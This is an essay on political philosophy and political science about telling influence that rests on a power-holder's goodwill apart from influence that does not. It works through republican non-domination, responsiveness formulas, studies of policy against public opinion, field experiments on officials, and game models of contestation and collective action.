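# Contestation, Exit and Veto as Measures of Influence That Does Not Depend on Goodwill

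## Influence that depends on goodwill and influence that does not

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to someone who can interfere in one's choices more or less at will, whether or not that person ever does. The idea comes from ancient Rome, where writers contrasted the slave, who lived at a master's discretion, with the free citizen, who did not. Contemporary philosophers who have revived it call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic rather than any modern party. The best known of them, Philip Pettit of Princeton University, describes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) a worker whose employer can fire them for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer chooses not to use this power, and the worker says what they like. In Pettit's view the worker has latitude but not liberty, because they can speak freely only as long as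 the employer is willing to let them.

Someone watching this worker through the election would see a person speaking freely, as they would at a nearby firm where a tribunal enforces a law against political dismissals. The two workers differ in what would happen if their employers turned hostile, which neither employer has done so far. It is similarly difficult to tell by observation why people get what they want from any power-holder, meaning an agent whose decisions other people want to influence, such as a government, a company, a spouse or an AI system. They may be able to make it respond, or they may be relying on its goodwill, meaning its present inclination to do what they want, which nothing forces it to keep.

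### The benevolent master

The standard illustration is harsher than Pettit's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* imagines a master who has a legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases, including whipping them, but who means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of an abusive master. A slave would even become freer as he learned over the years to read the master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this hard to believe, because the slave, though better off, has become more skilled at living under a master. They argue the same way about a colony whose imperial rulers neglect it. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the English had the power to make the American colonists pay one penny, the same power would let them take the colonists' last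 penny.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates the point with Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as one in which all the doors are open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. A person can still walk through whichever door they prefer, but only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Good treatment is therefore poor evidence on the question of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) says more strongly that when others merely decide not to bother us, this is "no evidence that we avoid domination". A record of good treatment shows only what the power-holder did with the disposition it had at the time, while domination depends on what it could do with a different one. Twenty years of kindness reveal no more about that than one year does, unless the power-holder's disposition worsened during those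 years. A long record does support a prediction that the kindness will continue.

Critics reply that the argument condemns too much. If the bare capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then every devoted caregiver dominates, even one who would never harm a patient, because they could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One answer relies on the words "with impunity" in Pettit's 1996 definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes when it applies the idea to AI. Pettit says that someone dominates to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that are another person's to make. Laws against abuse make it risky, though still possible, and a caregiver who would be severely punished for harming a patient cannot do it with impunity. On this reading, domination comes in degrees, and it lessens as the consequences for the person who interferes become more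 severe.

A deeper objection, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that talk of domination may be only a roundabout way of asking how secure people are against interference. If so, a probability would be enough to measure it. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, defends a version of this objection with an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. A bully named Barry will not let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest flatters him. Pettit holds that a theory of freedom as non-interference must count the flattery as a way of becoming free. Moen disagrees, because Ernest can have the apple only if he also grovels. Barry has therefore already narrowed what Ernest can do, and this counts as a loss of freedom under a theory that considers combinations of actions. Reliable legal rights make such losses less probable. Moen argues that, in practice, the institutions that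 satisfy Pettit's usual test of freedom are the ones that a believer in non-interference would want anyway.

Republicans answer that an exceptionally kind master is also unlikely to interfere, but is still a master. They want to limit his power rather than improve his character, which was the aim of the old books of advice to princes. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of freedom, which a measure of influence does not have to settle. The rest is a practical disagreement about how much weight to give a disposition that the power-holder will probably never have.

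### Responsiveness and robust influence

People can get what they want without having any influence. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) gives two examples of people who fare well with no power: the slave of a benevolent master, and a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority. The same is true in a variation on Pettit's worker example, where the employer fires critics of the government and the worker supports the government. The worker speaks their mind all year and keeps the job, but if they had changed their mind, they would have had to keep quiet or lose the job.

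What separates influence from luck is whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something different. This is responsiveness, and for a power-holder with disposition *d* it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

S(*d*) = P(outcome | people favour it, *d*) − P(outcome | people oppose it, *d*)

A value of 1 means that the outcome always follows what people want. A value of 0 means that their wishes make no difference, even if they like the result. A negative value means that the power-holder tends to do the opposite of what they ask. The voteless citizen scores 0, since the majority would have decided the outcome whatever that citizen wanted.

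The formula also avoids a problem Berlin pointed out. If a person is free whenever nothing blocks what they want, a prisoner can free himself by learning to like prison. S(*d*) compares what happens under both preferences, so it does not rise when people talk themselves into wanting what they were going to get.

Economists have measured power in a similar way. Basteck and Lojkine describe a person's influence by a menu, the set of outcomes that the person could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter whose ballot decides the result has both outcomes on the menu, so S is 1, while any other voter has only one, so S is 0. The paper builds on earlier work by Napel and Widgrén, who defined power over an outcome as its sensitivity to a small "tremble" in a person's preferences. But in Basteck and Lojkine's models,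 preferences are turned into outcomes by a fixed rule that nobody can stop following. Employers and governments can stop, which is why the formula includes *d*.

Robust influence is the responsiveness that remains when goodwill shrinks or disappears. It can be defined as the lowest value of S(*d*) across the dispositions that people have to take seriously, though how wide that range should be is disputed. The definition follows a 2012 formulation by Pettit, which *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* quotes. Pettit asks for an absence of interference that holds when we vary "what we ourselves" want to do and also what others want us to do. S(*d*) covers variation in what we want to do, and taking its lowest value over *d* covers variation in what others want us to do.

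Using the worst case has a recent precedent in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which studies a person who relies on an AI system that can only give advice. In this model, the person's power is the value they can guarantee for themselves by their best course of action when the adviser picks the messages that are worst for them. Oberman calls this Pettit's idea of non-domination "made quantitative", and requires that any measure of power should register steering and not luck. This quantity differs from the lowest S(*d*) because it measures how well a person can be sure of doing, while S(*d*) measures how closely outcomes follow their wishes. But the power-holder's kindness does not raise either measure.

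In a hypothetical example, two housing boards vote on proposals that their residents have views on. Each board's chair likes the residents but may one day be replaced by someone indifferent to them.

| Board and chair | Chance of approval if residents favour the proposal | Chance of approval if residents oppose it | S(*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A, present chair | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Board A, indifferent successor | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
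| Board B, present chair | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Board B, indifferent successor | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A researcher who surveyed the residents today and compared their wishes with the boards' votes would rank Board A higher, at 0.80 to Board B's 0.60. If these two dispositions are the ones to take seriously, robust influence is 0.05 at Board A and 0.55 at Board B, so the survey ranks the boards in the wrong order. Nearly all the influence that Board A's residents seem to have depends on the chair's goodwill and will end when the chair leaves.

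The disagreement between Moen and the republicans can now be put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the indifferent successor takes over. Average responsiveness is then 0.80 − 0.75*p* at Board A and 0.60 − 0.05*p* at Board B, and the two are equal when *p* is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Someone who weights dispositions by their likelihood will prefer Board A as long as *p* is below that level. Someone who takes the minimum will prefer Board B at any value of *p*, provided the successor is a serious possibility. The average counts responsiveness that depends on the chair's good nature as residents' influence, while the minimum is the same whether a bad chair arrives next month or may arrive in thirty years. It would be sensible to report both, but the figures for the successor are unknown.

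### Contestation, exit and veto as proxies

S(*d*) can be estimated for the power-holder as it is now, but robust influence depends on its value under dispositions that usually no one has seen, such as those of a successor who has not yet taken office or of a kindly employer who may later lose patience. Researchers then need an observable proxy from which to estimate robust influence. Three are in common use, and each can be illustrated with examples from the workplace and the home.

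Contestation means challenging a decision through a channel that can get it reviewed and changed. A worker contests a dismissal she believes was unfair by taking it to an impartial hearing. People contest the state's decisions in court, in the press or by protest.

Exit means leaving the relationship for an alternative, as when a worker resigns and takes a job elsewhere. A threat to leave is credible when leaving is better than staying and accepting the loss, but often it is no better. According to *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, a departing worker may face poverty at worst, and at best a period of insecurity, the loss of standing built up in the old job, and a new boss much like the last one. The employer, meanwhile, can usually replace the worker at little cost.

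A veto is the power to stop a decision from taking effect by withholding consent or cooperation. If a couple own a house jointly and selling it requires both signatures, either can prevent the sale by declining to sign.

Contestation, exit and veto all fit the republican programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only two ways to make someone less of a master are to curb his arbitrary power and to reduce his subjects' dependency on him. Contestation and vetoes curb arbitrary power, and affordable exit reduces dependency. Each could also explain the figures for Board B. Its residents might be able to send a decision to an outside panel, block it by a vote of their own, or move out cheaply and leave the board with empty flats.

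One way a proxy can err is by showing influence where there is none. Board A could have an appeals panel too, but with members whom the chair appoints and can remove, and an observer who only counted panels would score the boards equally. Moen raises the more general worry that legal protection depends on the wills of the officials who apply the law, so a channel for appeals may only shift people's dependence from the chair's goodwill to the judge's. The definition of robust influence does not remove this problem, because it varies the power-holder's disposition while holding everyone else's fixed.

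The other error is to miss influence that exists. Pettit allows that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, can be enough to keep a richer neighbour from using certain powers, even without the law. An observer who looked only for courts, exits and vetoes would find none in such a neighbourhood and might wrongly conclude that its poorer residents live at the mercy of the richer ones.

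There are four positions on what to measure. Some would measure responsiveness by tracing how outcomes change when preferences change, as studies of public opinion and policy try to do. Others start with contestation, because a decision that outsiders can review and reverse does not depend only on the decider's goodwill. Those who favour exit argue that a power-holder that could lose people has a reason to respond to them, however it feels about them. Those who put vetoes first argue that people can count only on their ability to block decisions, because a veto works without the power-holder's agreement.

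## The case for measuring responsiveness directly

Those who favour measuring responsiveness directly treat influence as a causal relation. They vary what people want, or what the power-holder knows about it, and check whether outcomes change. In their view, an appeals panel, a right to leave or a veto is only a possible cause of responsiveness, and a researcher who can observe responsiveness itself does not need to infer it from possible causes.

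An institution can also work exactly as designed and still push outcomes the wrong way. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, shows this for Pettit's model of democracy, in which the government must respect every policy-making norm that all citizens accept. Ingham's example has two citizens and three possible policies, x, y and z. The government likes z best, then x, then y. Both citizens accept a principle of fair opportunity that rules out z, so the government settles for x. The second citizen objects to x because she also believes in a strict meritocracy that only y would satisfy. She later replaces both principles with one that permits only x, the policy already in force. The two citizens now share no principle that rules out z, so her coming to favour x leads the government to switch to z. The government respected the shared norms throughout, yet her influence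 over policy x, measured as S(*d*), is −1.

### Power and luck

In his 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry defined terms for separating influence from luck. He called a person's chance of getting a desired outcome by trying for it their success, and their chance of getting it without trying their luck. Their decisiveness is their success minus their luck. Suppose a trade association wins 80 per cent of its battles, but the government would have sided with it 75 per cent of the time anyway. Its luck is 75 per cent, and its decisiveness is only 5 percentage points.

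Political scientists who study representation often measure congruence, the share of decisions that match what most constituents want, which is close to Barry's success. Others measure responsiveness, the slope of a line that relates decisions to opinion. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, calculates both for the same votes. In some American states, citizens can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed, so Matsusaka could compare each legislator's vote with the verdict of that legislator's own district on the same law. In 4,192 votes on 33 laws, congruence was 66 per cent, when coin-tossing would have produced 50. Each additional percentage point of public support went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. But when Matsusaka compared groups of legislators, the slope was sometimes steeper for the group that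 matched its constituents less often.

Matsusaka shows how this can happen with an example of two places where the minimum wage starts at $11. In the first, citizens want $10, then change their minds and want $11, and the government does nothing. In the second, citizens want $8, then $9, and the government raises the wage from $11 to $12. The second government has responded dollar for dollar, but only the first has given its citizens what they want. Matsusaka concludes that responsiveness is a bad proxy for congruence and asks what else it could be used for. One answer is measuring influence. The citizens of the first place are lucky in Barry's sense, while those of the second can move the wage, even though it is still $3 higher than they want.

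However, a slope across districts does not measure S(*d*). The slope would be steep even if progressive districts elected progressive legislators who then ignored their constituents.

### Regressions of policy on opinion

The best-known attempt to separate influence from luck across a whole country is a 2014 article on American policy by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It uses Gilens's data on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. Gilens used surveys to estimate support for each proposal at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether the proposal became law within four years. In every income group, proposals with more support were more likely to be adopted. But the groups had similar preferences. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between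 support at the 50th and 90th percentiles. A government that responded only to the affluent would therefore have seemed to respond to everyone.

Gilens therefore looked only at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. For these, the coefficient relating support to adoption was 0.46 at the 90th income percentile and a statistically insignificant 0.02 at the 10th. A second method, which Gilens and Page also used in their article, put the preferences of different groups into one regression. It also showed that policy was related to the preferences of the affluent but not to those of the middle.

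Policymakers may attend to only one of two groups and still give the other what it wants. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, calls this coincidental representation in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), and argues that it can happen even when the groups differ. Suppose 72 per cent of middle-income people want more school funding and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, while among the affluent the figures are 60 and 40. The groups are 12 points apart on both questions, but both support school funding more than a higher minimum wage, so a government that follows only the affluent will still tend to pass what the middle wants most. In Gilens's data, the middle and the affluent were within 10 points of each other on 82 per cent of the questions, and on the remaining questions the two groups' levels of support still had a correlation of 0.68.

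Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that influence over policy is different from congruence with it. Gilens and Page had written that ordinary citizens often win, though as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Enns (2015) responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* by calculating what the middle had lost on the proposals that Gilens's reply singled out. If middle-income people had got what they wanted as often as the affluent did, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1 per cent of all the proposals. That figure may help explain why the middle does not revolt, which was Enns's question, but it does not measure the middle's influence, because it depends on how often the two groups happened to agree in those years.

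Both sides still assumed that Gilens's regressions had identified who had influence. Bashir (2015) challenged this assumption in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointing out that the article's main claims were causal and that the groups' preferences were highly correlated. The most damaging criticism came from Enns (2026), who found that Gilens had produced a case of Simpson's paradox by keeping only the proposals with a gap. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that exists in each of two sets of data disappears when they are combined.

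At the same level of support among the poor, proposals that the affluent liked better than the poor did were more likely to pass. These proposals also tended to have low support among the poor because of how Gilens had selected them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a proposal's chance of passing rises by half a percentage point for each point of support among the poor, and is 10 points higher at every level of support if the affluent like it better. A proposal of this kind with 30 per cent support among the poor might have a 40 per cent chance. A proposal that the poor like better, with 50 per cent support among them, would also have a 40 per cent chance. A line through the two proposals on a graph is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence, even though their support raises the chance of passing for both kinds of proposal.

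Enns tested whether this could explain Gilens's result by simulating 1,000 datasets in which the 10th and 90th percentiles had equal influence, with a true coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data. Enns then corrected the method for the paradox and tested it on simulated policies that followed the affluent and ignored the poor entirely. It gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, although the true value was zero.

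Gilens's data therefore cannot settle whose preferences policy follows. The same problem weakens the more reassuring studies that found similar responsiveness to different income groups, among which Enns lists *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien. Because the groups' preferences are highly correlated, we would expect this result whoever was in charge. Enns also found that the opinion of the public as a whole predicted policy, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups. This is better evidence that the public matters, though politicians and voters could still be reacting separately to the same events. Enns recommends that researchers turn to other methods, including field experiments.

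### Experiments on legislators

An experiment can separate responsiveness from coincidental agreement. Suppose a researcher sends poll results to a randomly chosen half of a legislature. On average, the two halves will have the same personal views, donors and kinds of district, so coincidental agreement with constituents will be equally common in both. It cancels out when the researcher subtracts one half's rate of agreement from the other's.

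Daniel Butler and David Nickerson measured responsiveness directly in New Mexico in 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, points out that the original analysis did not allow for the possibility that legislators shared the results with each other. If they did, some of the comparison group also saw the results, and the difference between the halves no longer measures the effect of the information.

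Later attempts to inform legislators have been less successful. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited more than 2,000 American legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought. About 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating their constituents' opinions. This result concerns what legislators believed rather than how they voted, so it does not contradict the New Mexico result. It does show a limitation of the method, which varies information about preferences while the preferences stay the same. An experiment of this kind may find no effect because legislators do not care what the public thinks, because they never opened the message, or because they already knew the figures, and S(*d*) is low only in the first case.

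A larger problem, even if every legislator read the results with care, is that the experiment samples only the people in office at the time. A perfect experiment on Board A, with its well-disposed chair, would return 0.80 and miss the drop to 0.05 under an indifferent successor. Random assignment removes luck in Barry's sense, where the power-holder happens to want the same thing as the people, but it doesn't remove the luck of having a power-holder who happens to care what they want.

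### Threats and requests in Chinese counties

One response is to vary people's leverage and see whether the power-holder behaves differently. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) did this with local governments in China, where citizens can post requests on official web forums. The researchers posted a letter to 2,103 counties from a fictitious man asking for help. He and his wife had lost their jobs, and he was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. His residential committee had told him that he was not eligible for Dibao, China's minimum income payment. Each county received one of four versions of the letter, chosen at random.

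| Version of the letter | What the writer added | Counties | Counties that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 519 | 32% |
| Collective action | Others nearby had the same problem, and without help they would see what they could do together | 525 | 42% |
| Complaint to superiors | Without help he would have to report the problem to higher officials | 531 | 40% |
| Loyalty | He was a long-standing Communist Party member who had always followed its leadership | 528 | 36% |

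Both threats had statistically significant effects, while the 4-point effect of professing loyalty could have been due to chance. The size of the effect from hinting at acting together surprised the researchers, since most people who had commented on the design thought the hint was too mild to matter. The hint also made counties about 6 points more likely to send detailed, direct information.

Chen and colleagues distinguish accountability, which depends on someone's ability to punish officials, from responsiveness, which can come from benevolence or from goals that happen to coincide. This is close to the distinction between robust influence and goodwill. The 32 points in the table probably reflect some leverage as well as goodwill, because the offices that handle these posts know that their superiors evaluate them on how quickly and fully they deal with requests. They therefore have a reason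 to answer even a polite letter. The 10 points for the collective-action letter may also include some goodwill, since the writer mentions that other families nearby are in difficulty, and a kind official might take more trouble over a widespread problem. The threat to complain gives officials no such information about need, so its 8 points are better evidence that they were responding to pressure.

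The source of this pressure is less clear. A complaint to superiors works only if the superiors want to know about ignored requests and will hold them against the county. The citizen's leverage therefore depends on what higher officials currently care about, and if they stopped caring, the 8 points could disappear without any change in the county's own attitude. Collective action may not depend on superiors in the same way. Officials might fear a protest because it would damage their careers, which again depends on their superiors, or because it would disrupt their work and their opportunities for personal gain, which does not. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In a short summary of the study, Chen and colleagues say that citizen engagement seems to matter whether the pressure comes from above or below. That is true of response rates today, but how much of the effect would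 survive a change of policy in Beijing depends on where the pressure comes from.

A reply on a web forum also takes a county very little effort, and the researchers did not measure whether counties would have granted the payment. Officials who answer a threatening letter more often may be trying to placate the writer rather than doing what he asks.

### Varying the power-holder as well

Defenders of direct measurement accept that testing one power-holder is not enough, so they propose testing several. If outcomes follow people's wishes under both a friendly power-holder and an indifferent one, the responsiveness does not depend on friendliness. Researchers can conclude this without a theory about which institution produces it.

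Legislatures come closest to supplying the data, because many people hold the same office under the same rules. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, uses the 4,192 referendum votes to examine whether legislators vote as their districts wish because they share their voters' ideology or because they fear losing the next election. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72 per cent of the time. This sets a rough ceiling of 0.28 on S(*d*) for a legislator of given ideology, because the chance of an ideological vote is 0.72 when the district disagrees and cannot exceed 1 when it agrees. The ceiling may be too low for laws in general, because all of these laws had provoked a challenge.

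Tests that vary the incentive to follow voters support the same conclusion. Legislators who could run again were no more likely to vote with their districts than those in their last permitted term, who had no re-election to worry about. Close elections and media attention made no reliable difference either. However, Giger, Klüver and Witko (2019) found that Democrats were more responsive after a close election, though Republicans were not. Matsusaka also notes that most studies of incumbents whose constituents changed their opinions found some adjustment. On balance, much of the agreement between American legislators and their voters seems to rest on goodwill, in the sense that legislators already wanted to vote that way. Choosing legislators gives voters real influence over who holds power, but much less control over what those legislators do on a particular law.

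To estimate robust influence in this way, a researcher needs to observe preferences varying under each of several power-holders while the rules stay the same. The power-holders must also change for reasons unrelated to what people want, as when a leader reaches a term limit or dies suddenly in office. Otherwise a shift in opinion may bring in both the new power-holder and the new policy. And the researcher has to measure power-holders' dispositions by something other than the decisions under study. This is difficult even with legislators, because the usual ideology scores summarise past votes, which may already reflect pressure from constituents.

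The samples required are large. With about 525 counties for each letter, the estimated effect of a threat in China had a standard error of 3 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment could use two letters, one plain and one threatening, and two kinds of county leader, with 525 counties in each of the four combinations, or 2,100 in all. The difference between the threat's effects under the two kinds of leader would have a standard error of about 4.2 points (√2 × 3). An 8-point effect that disappeared under hostile leaders would be at the edge of what the study could detect. A worker with one employer, or a country with one government, provides far fewer than 2,100 cases.

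More data of this kind would not cover dispositions that no office-holder has yet had. Robust influence depends on the worst case, which may involve one of these dispositions. Researchers can stage some of the missing cases, as auditors do when they plant errors to see whether an overseer catches them, but they cannot make a government hostile for an experiment. For such cases, they have to work out what a hostile power-holder could do and what it would lose by doing it.

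## The case for measuring channels of contestation

Republican political theorists believe that a power-holder that expects people to challenge its decisions has to take their wishes into account, whatever it feels about them. Pettit has developed this idea most fully, as a theory of how citizens can control a state.

### From influence to control

Pettit thinks influence alone is too weak to protect anyone. In an example Ingham takes from Pettit's work, a man waving his arms in an intersection affects the traffic only by causing chaos, whereas a police officer doing the same controls it because drivers follow the signals. In *Democratic influence*, Pettit (2012) therefore divides control into influence and direction, and wants citizens to have an equal share in both.

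The measure S(*d*) excludes the man in the road, since cars are no more likely to turn left when he wants them to. But S(*d*) can be high for a government that follows the majority and ignores everyone else, or that listens only as long as it wants to. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2012) sets further conditions that rule out these cases, requiring popular influence to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

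Influence is individualized when each citizen has it, not just the majority. Elections cannot provide this on their own, because a voter who is always on the losing side may never affect who governs, and elections give even a winning voter no way to object to a particular decision. In the 2026 paper, Pettit therefore adds contestation to what he calls selectional control, the power to choose who governs. Any individual or group can challenge what officials do, in the courts, in the media or in the streets. Challengers act in the people's name as long as others accept them in this role, and judges or voters decide whether the challenge succeeds.

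Influence is unconditioned when it does not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. Courts and elections do not guarantee this, since a government could ignore a judgment or cancel a vote. Pettit's answer is that citizens must be disposed to resist. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) describes two levels of popular control. Citizens ordinarily control the government by campaigning, voting and going to court. If it attacks those procedures, they can turn to constitutional resistance, and a government that expects this has a reason to leave the procedures alone, even if it despises them. Citizens may never have to resist, but it must be generally known that anyone who protests against an abuse can expect others to back them. Lovett and Pettit accept that this may not be true in democracies where officials intimidate citizens or where citizens are too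 indifferent.

Influence is efficacious when it reaches the decisions it is supposed to affect. Pettit would insulate the channels of influence from electoral pressure and private lobbies, as a country does when it stops politicians from drawing constituency boundaries that would benefit them.

According to Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, a legitimate state should provide ways to contest its laws, and one way, open under any legal system, is to break a law publicly and accept the punishment to communicate that the law should change. An observer therefore learns little about a regime from the fact that people can object. Regimes differ in how much people suffer for objecting and in what their objections achieve.

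### The eyeball test and the tough-luck test

Pettit added two tests to the theory after 1997 to help decide when people have enough protection. The eyeball test applies to relations between citizens. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Pettit explains in 2026 that the test is whether people have such reasons, whatever they feel. A timid person may fear someone who has no power over them, and a brave person may defy someone who does. Deferring to someone to win their affection does not count as a failure either.

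The tough-luck test applies to the state. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near someone's home. The system passes if that person has good reason to think this was just tough luck, because a properly working system would have made the same decision without any hostility towards them. The system can pass even if officials were hostile, as long as their hostility did not affect the decision.

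Direct tests of responsiveness vary what people want while the power-holder stays the same. The tough-luck test instead varies the officials' attitude while the people stay the same, so it cannot establish influence by itself. A lottery to choose the site of the prison would pass, even though nobody living near the chosen site had any say. Pettit avoids this result by also requiring that citizens share, with a degree of equality, in controlling the state.

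Pettit would stop the state from trapping its citizens by giving them a constitutional right to leave, and from singling people out by requiring general laws and independent judges. A state under both constraints could still impose any uniform laws it liked, so Pettit relies on elections and contestation to limit this remaining power.

### What interference costs

The eyeball test includes no measure of how much protection is enough. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) approaches that question with a simple game between a power-holder, A, and a person, B, who is deciding whether to do something, such as publish an article criticising A.

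A moves first and can either intervene or refrain. A intervenes by making publishing impossible or by attaching a penalty that makes it worse for B than keeping quiet. B then decides whether to publish. The number *v* is how much A values B's silence, and it is negative if A wants the article published. Ingham and Lovett call *v* A's type and let it take any value, because they want to know what A would do if A's preferences were different. The number *c* is how much A loses by intervening, and it is always greater than zero.

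We can solve the game by starting with B's choice. B will publish if A has refrained and keep quiet if A has intervened. A therefore gets *v* − *c* by intervening and 0 by refraining, and will intervene whenever *v* is greater than *c*. *v* is part of the power-holder's disposition *d*, while *c* depends on its circumstances. A court can raise *c* even though it cannot change *v*.

Suppose a mayor can revoke the licence of a café owner who criticises the council. Ten people might hold the office, and they value silencing the owner at −5, 0, 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 20 thousand euros. For any of them, the time and awkwardness of revoking the licence would be a loss equivalent to €1,000.

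| What the café owner can do | The mayor intervenes if *v* is above | Mayors who would intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| Go to a tribunal that fines the mayor 10 if the owner wins, which happens half the time | 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Go to a tribunal that imposes the same fine and also restores the licence | 12 | 1 of 10 |

The fine raises the expected cost of intervening from 1 to 6, because the mayor has an even chance of paying 10. If the tribunal can also restore the licence, the mayor silences the owner only half the time, so he or she gains from intervening only if half of *v* exceeds 6. Letting the tribunal restore the licence goes beyond Ingham and Lovett's game, where an intervention always works. It suggests that the power to reverse a decision can protect people even when it adds nothing to the penalty.

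One of the ten mayors would still intervene. We can always imagine someone spiteful enough to accept the penalty, however severe, and if every imaginable type counted, nobody would ever be free. Ingham and Lovett therefore treat some types as ignorable. A set of types is ignorable if making it common knowledge that A did not belong to the set would make no significant practical difference. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A's power is sufficiently constrained if all the types who would use it are ignorable.

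Their example of an ignorable type is a person willing to serve a long prison sentence to hold a housemate captive. If it became common knowledge that the person would never do this, the housemate would go on living as before. A slave owner, by contrast, only has to cross a lawn in the blistering sun and give an order to the foreman. If it became common knowledge that he would never go to that trouble, the slave could stop flattering him.

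Whether a type is ignorable depends on more than how likely it is. Under traditional family law, a wife might be certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her from taking a job. But employers who are less sure of him may not try to recruit her, and if she expects this, she has less reason to train. She and the employers would behave differently if his good nature were common knowledge. His hostile types are therefore not ignorable, even though she assigns them zero probability.

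This is one way to decide which dispositions to include when looking for the lowest value of S(*d*). It also gives an observer behavior to look for, such as café owners toning down their criticism or suppliers avoiding a café whose owner has annoyed the mayor. People who do these things are acting as if a hostile mayor is a real possibility.

But the definition seems to go wrong when people do not know about a power. If no one in town realises that the mayor can revoke licences, no one takes precautions, and learning that the mayor was harmless would not change how anyone behaves. Under the definition, the hostile types are then ignorable and the café owners are free. Pettit (2026) holds that people can be dominated without being aware of it, as long as the power-holder knows it has the power. His view is the safer guide here for an observer, who should examine what the mayor can do as well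 as how the townspeople behave.

### When a group has no power

Citizens usually have to act together to penalize a government. Ingham and Lovett extend their model to two people who can stop B only if both contribute. Suppose each values success at 10 and loses 3 by contributing. The table gives each person's gain, with the first person's gain first.

| | The second person contributes | The second person does not |
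|---|---|---|
| The first person contributes | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| The first person does not | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If each person expects the other to contribute, both will, and each gains 7. If each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, because contributing alone would lose them 3. Either outcome can last, because neither person can do better by changing course alone. Making success more valuable does not help, because a person who expects to act alone still expects to lose 3, even if success is worth 1,000.

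Ingham and Lovett count a group as able to do something only if its members would do it whenever each of them cared enough. Two people who expect nothing of each other fail this condition, even if nothing stops them from acting together. Ingham and Lovett call such a group a mere multitude, and a group that has solved this coordination problem a team. Large groups have further difficulties, since their members may hope to leave the effort to others and are often unsure what the others want. The subjects of the old European monarchies could have overthrown their kings if enough of them had acted, but they normally had no way to coordinate, and successful revolutions were rare. The number of discontented citizens is therefore a poor measure of their power, which also depends on what they expect of one another.

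### Whether the people could dominate each citizen

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that republican freedom is impossible, because the power that citizens need against the state would also be a power over each of them. Citizens in a working democracy have no standing arrangements for constitutional resistance, so if they have the power to resist, it must be because they could come together to do it. But the customers in a café could also come together to throw out the next person who walks in. Only their own decency prevents them, and republicans do not accept that as protection. Everyone would live at the mercy of countless possible gangs, the largest of which is the people as a whole. Niko Kolodny, who pressed the same objection in 2023, adds that a people able to check the state could harm an individual by lifting the check and letting the state inflict the harm.

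Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might act together do not yet have the ability to do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours would be strong enough together to overpower her, but even two who wanted to could not do it unless each knew what the other wanted and both knew of a plan, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, it would be risky for either of them even to raise the subject.

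Where people do have this shared awareness, Lovett and Pettit agree that the group dominates, even if it never acts. Their example is an African American who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders the newcomer to get out, the rest will help enforce the order.

Ingham and Lovett apply the same reasoning to Simpson's example of a Dalit (a member of a caste once called untouchable) who breaks a caste rule in front of villagers who have all privately rejected caste. If the villagers also believe that everyone else has rejected it, a villager who changed their mind and wanted to enforce the rule would expect no help, so the group has no power over the Dalit. But if it is common knowledge that people in the area generally join in enforcing caste rules, the Dalit is dominated, even if these particular villagers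 are tolerant.

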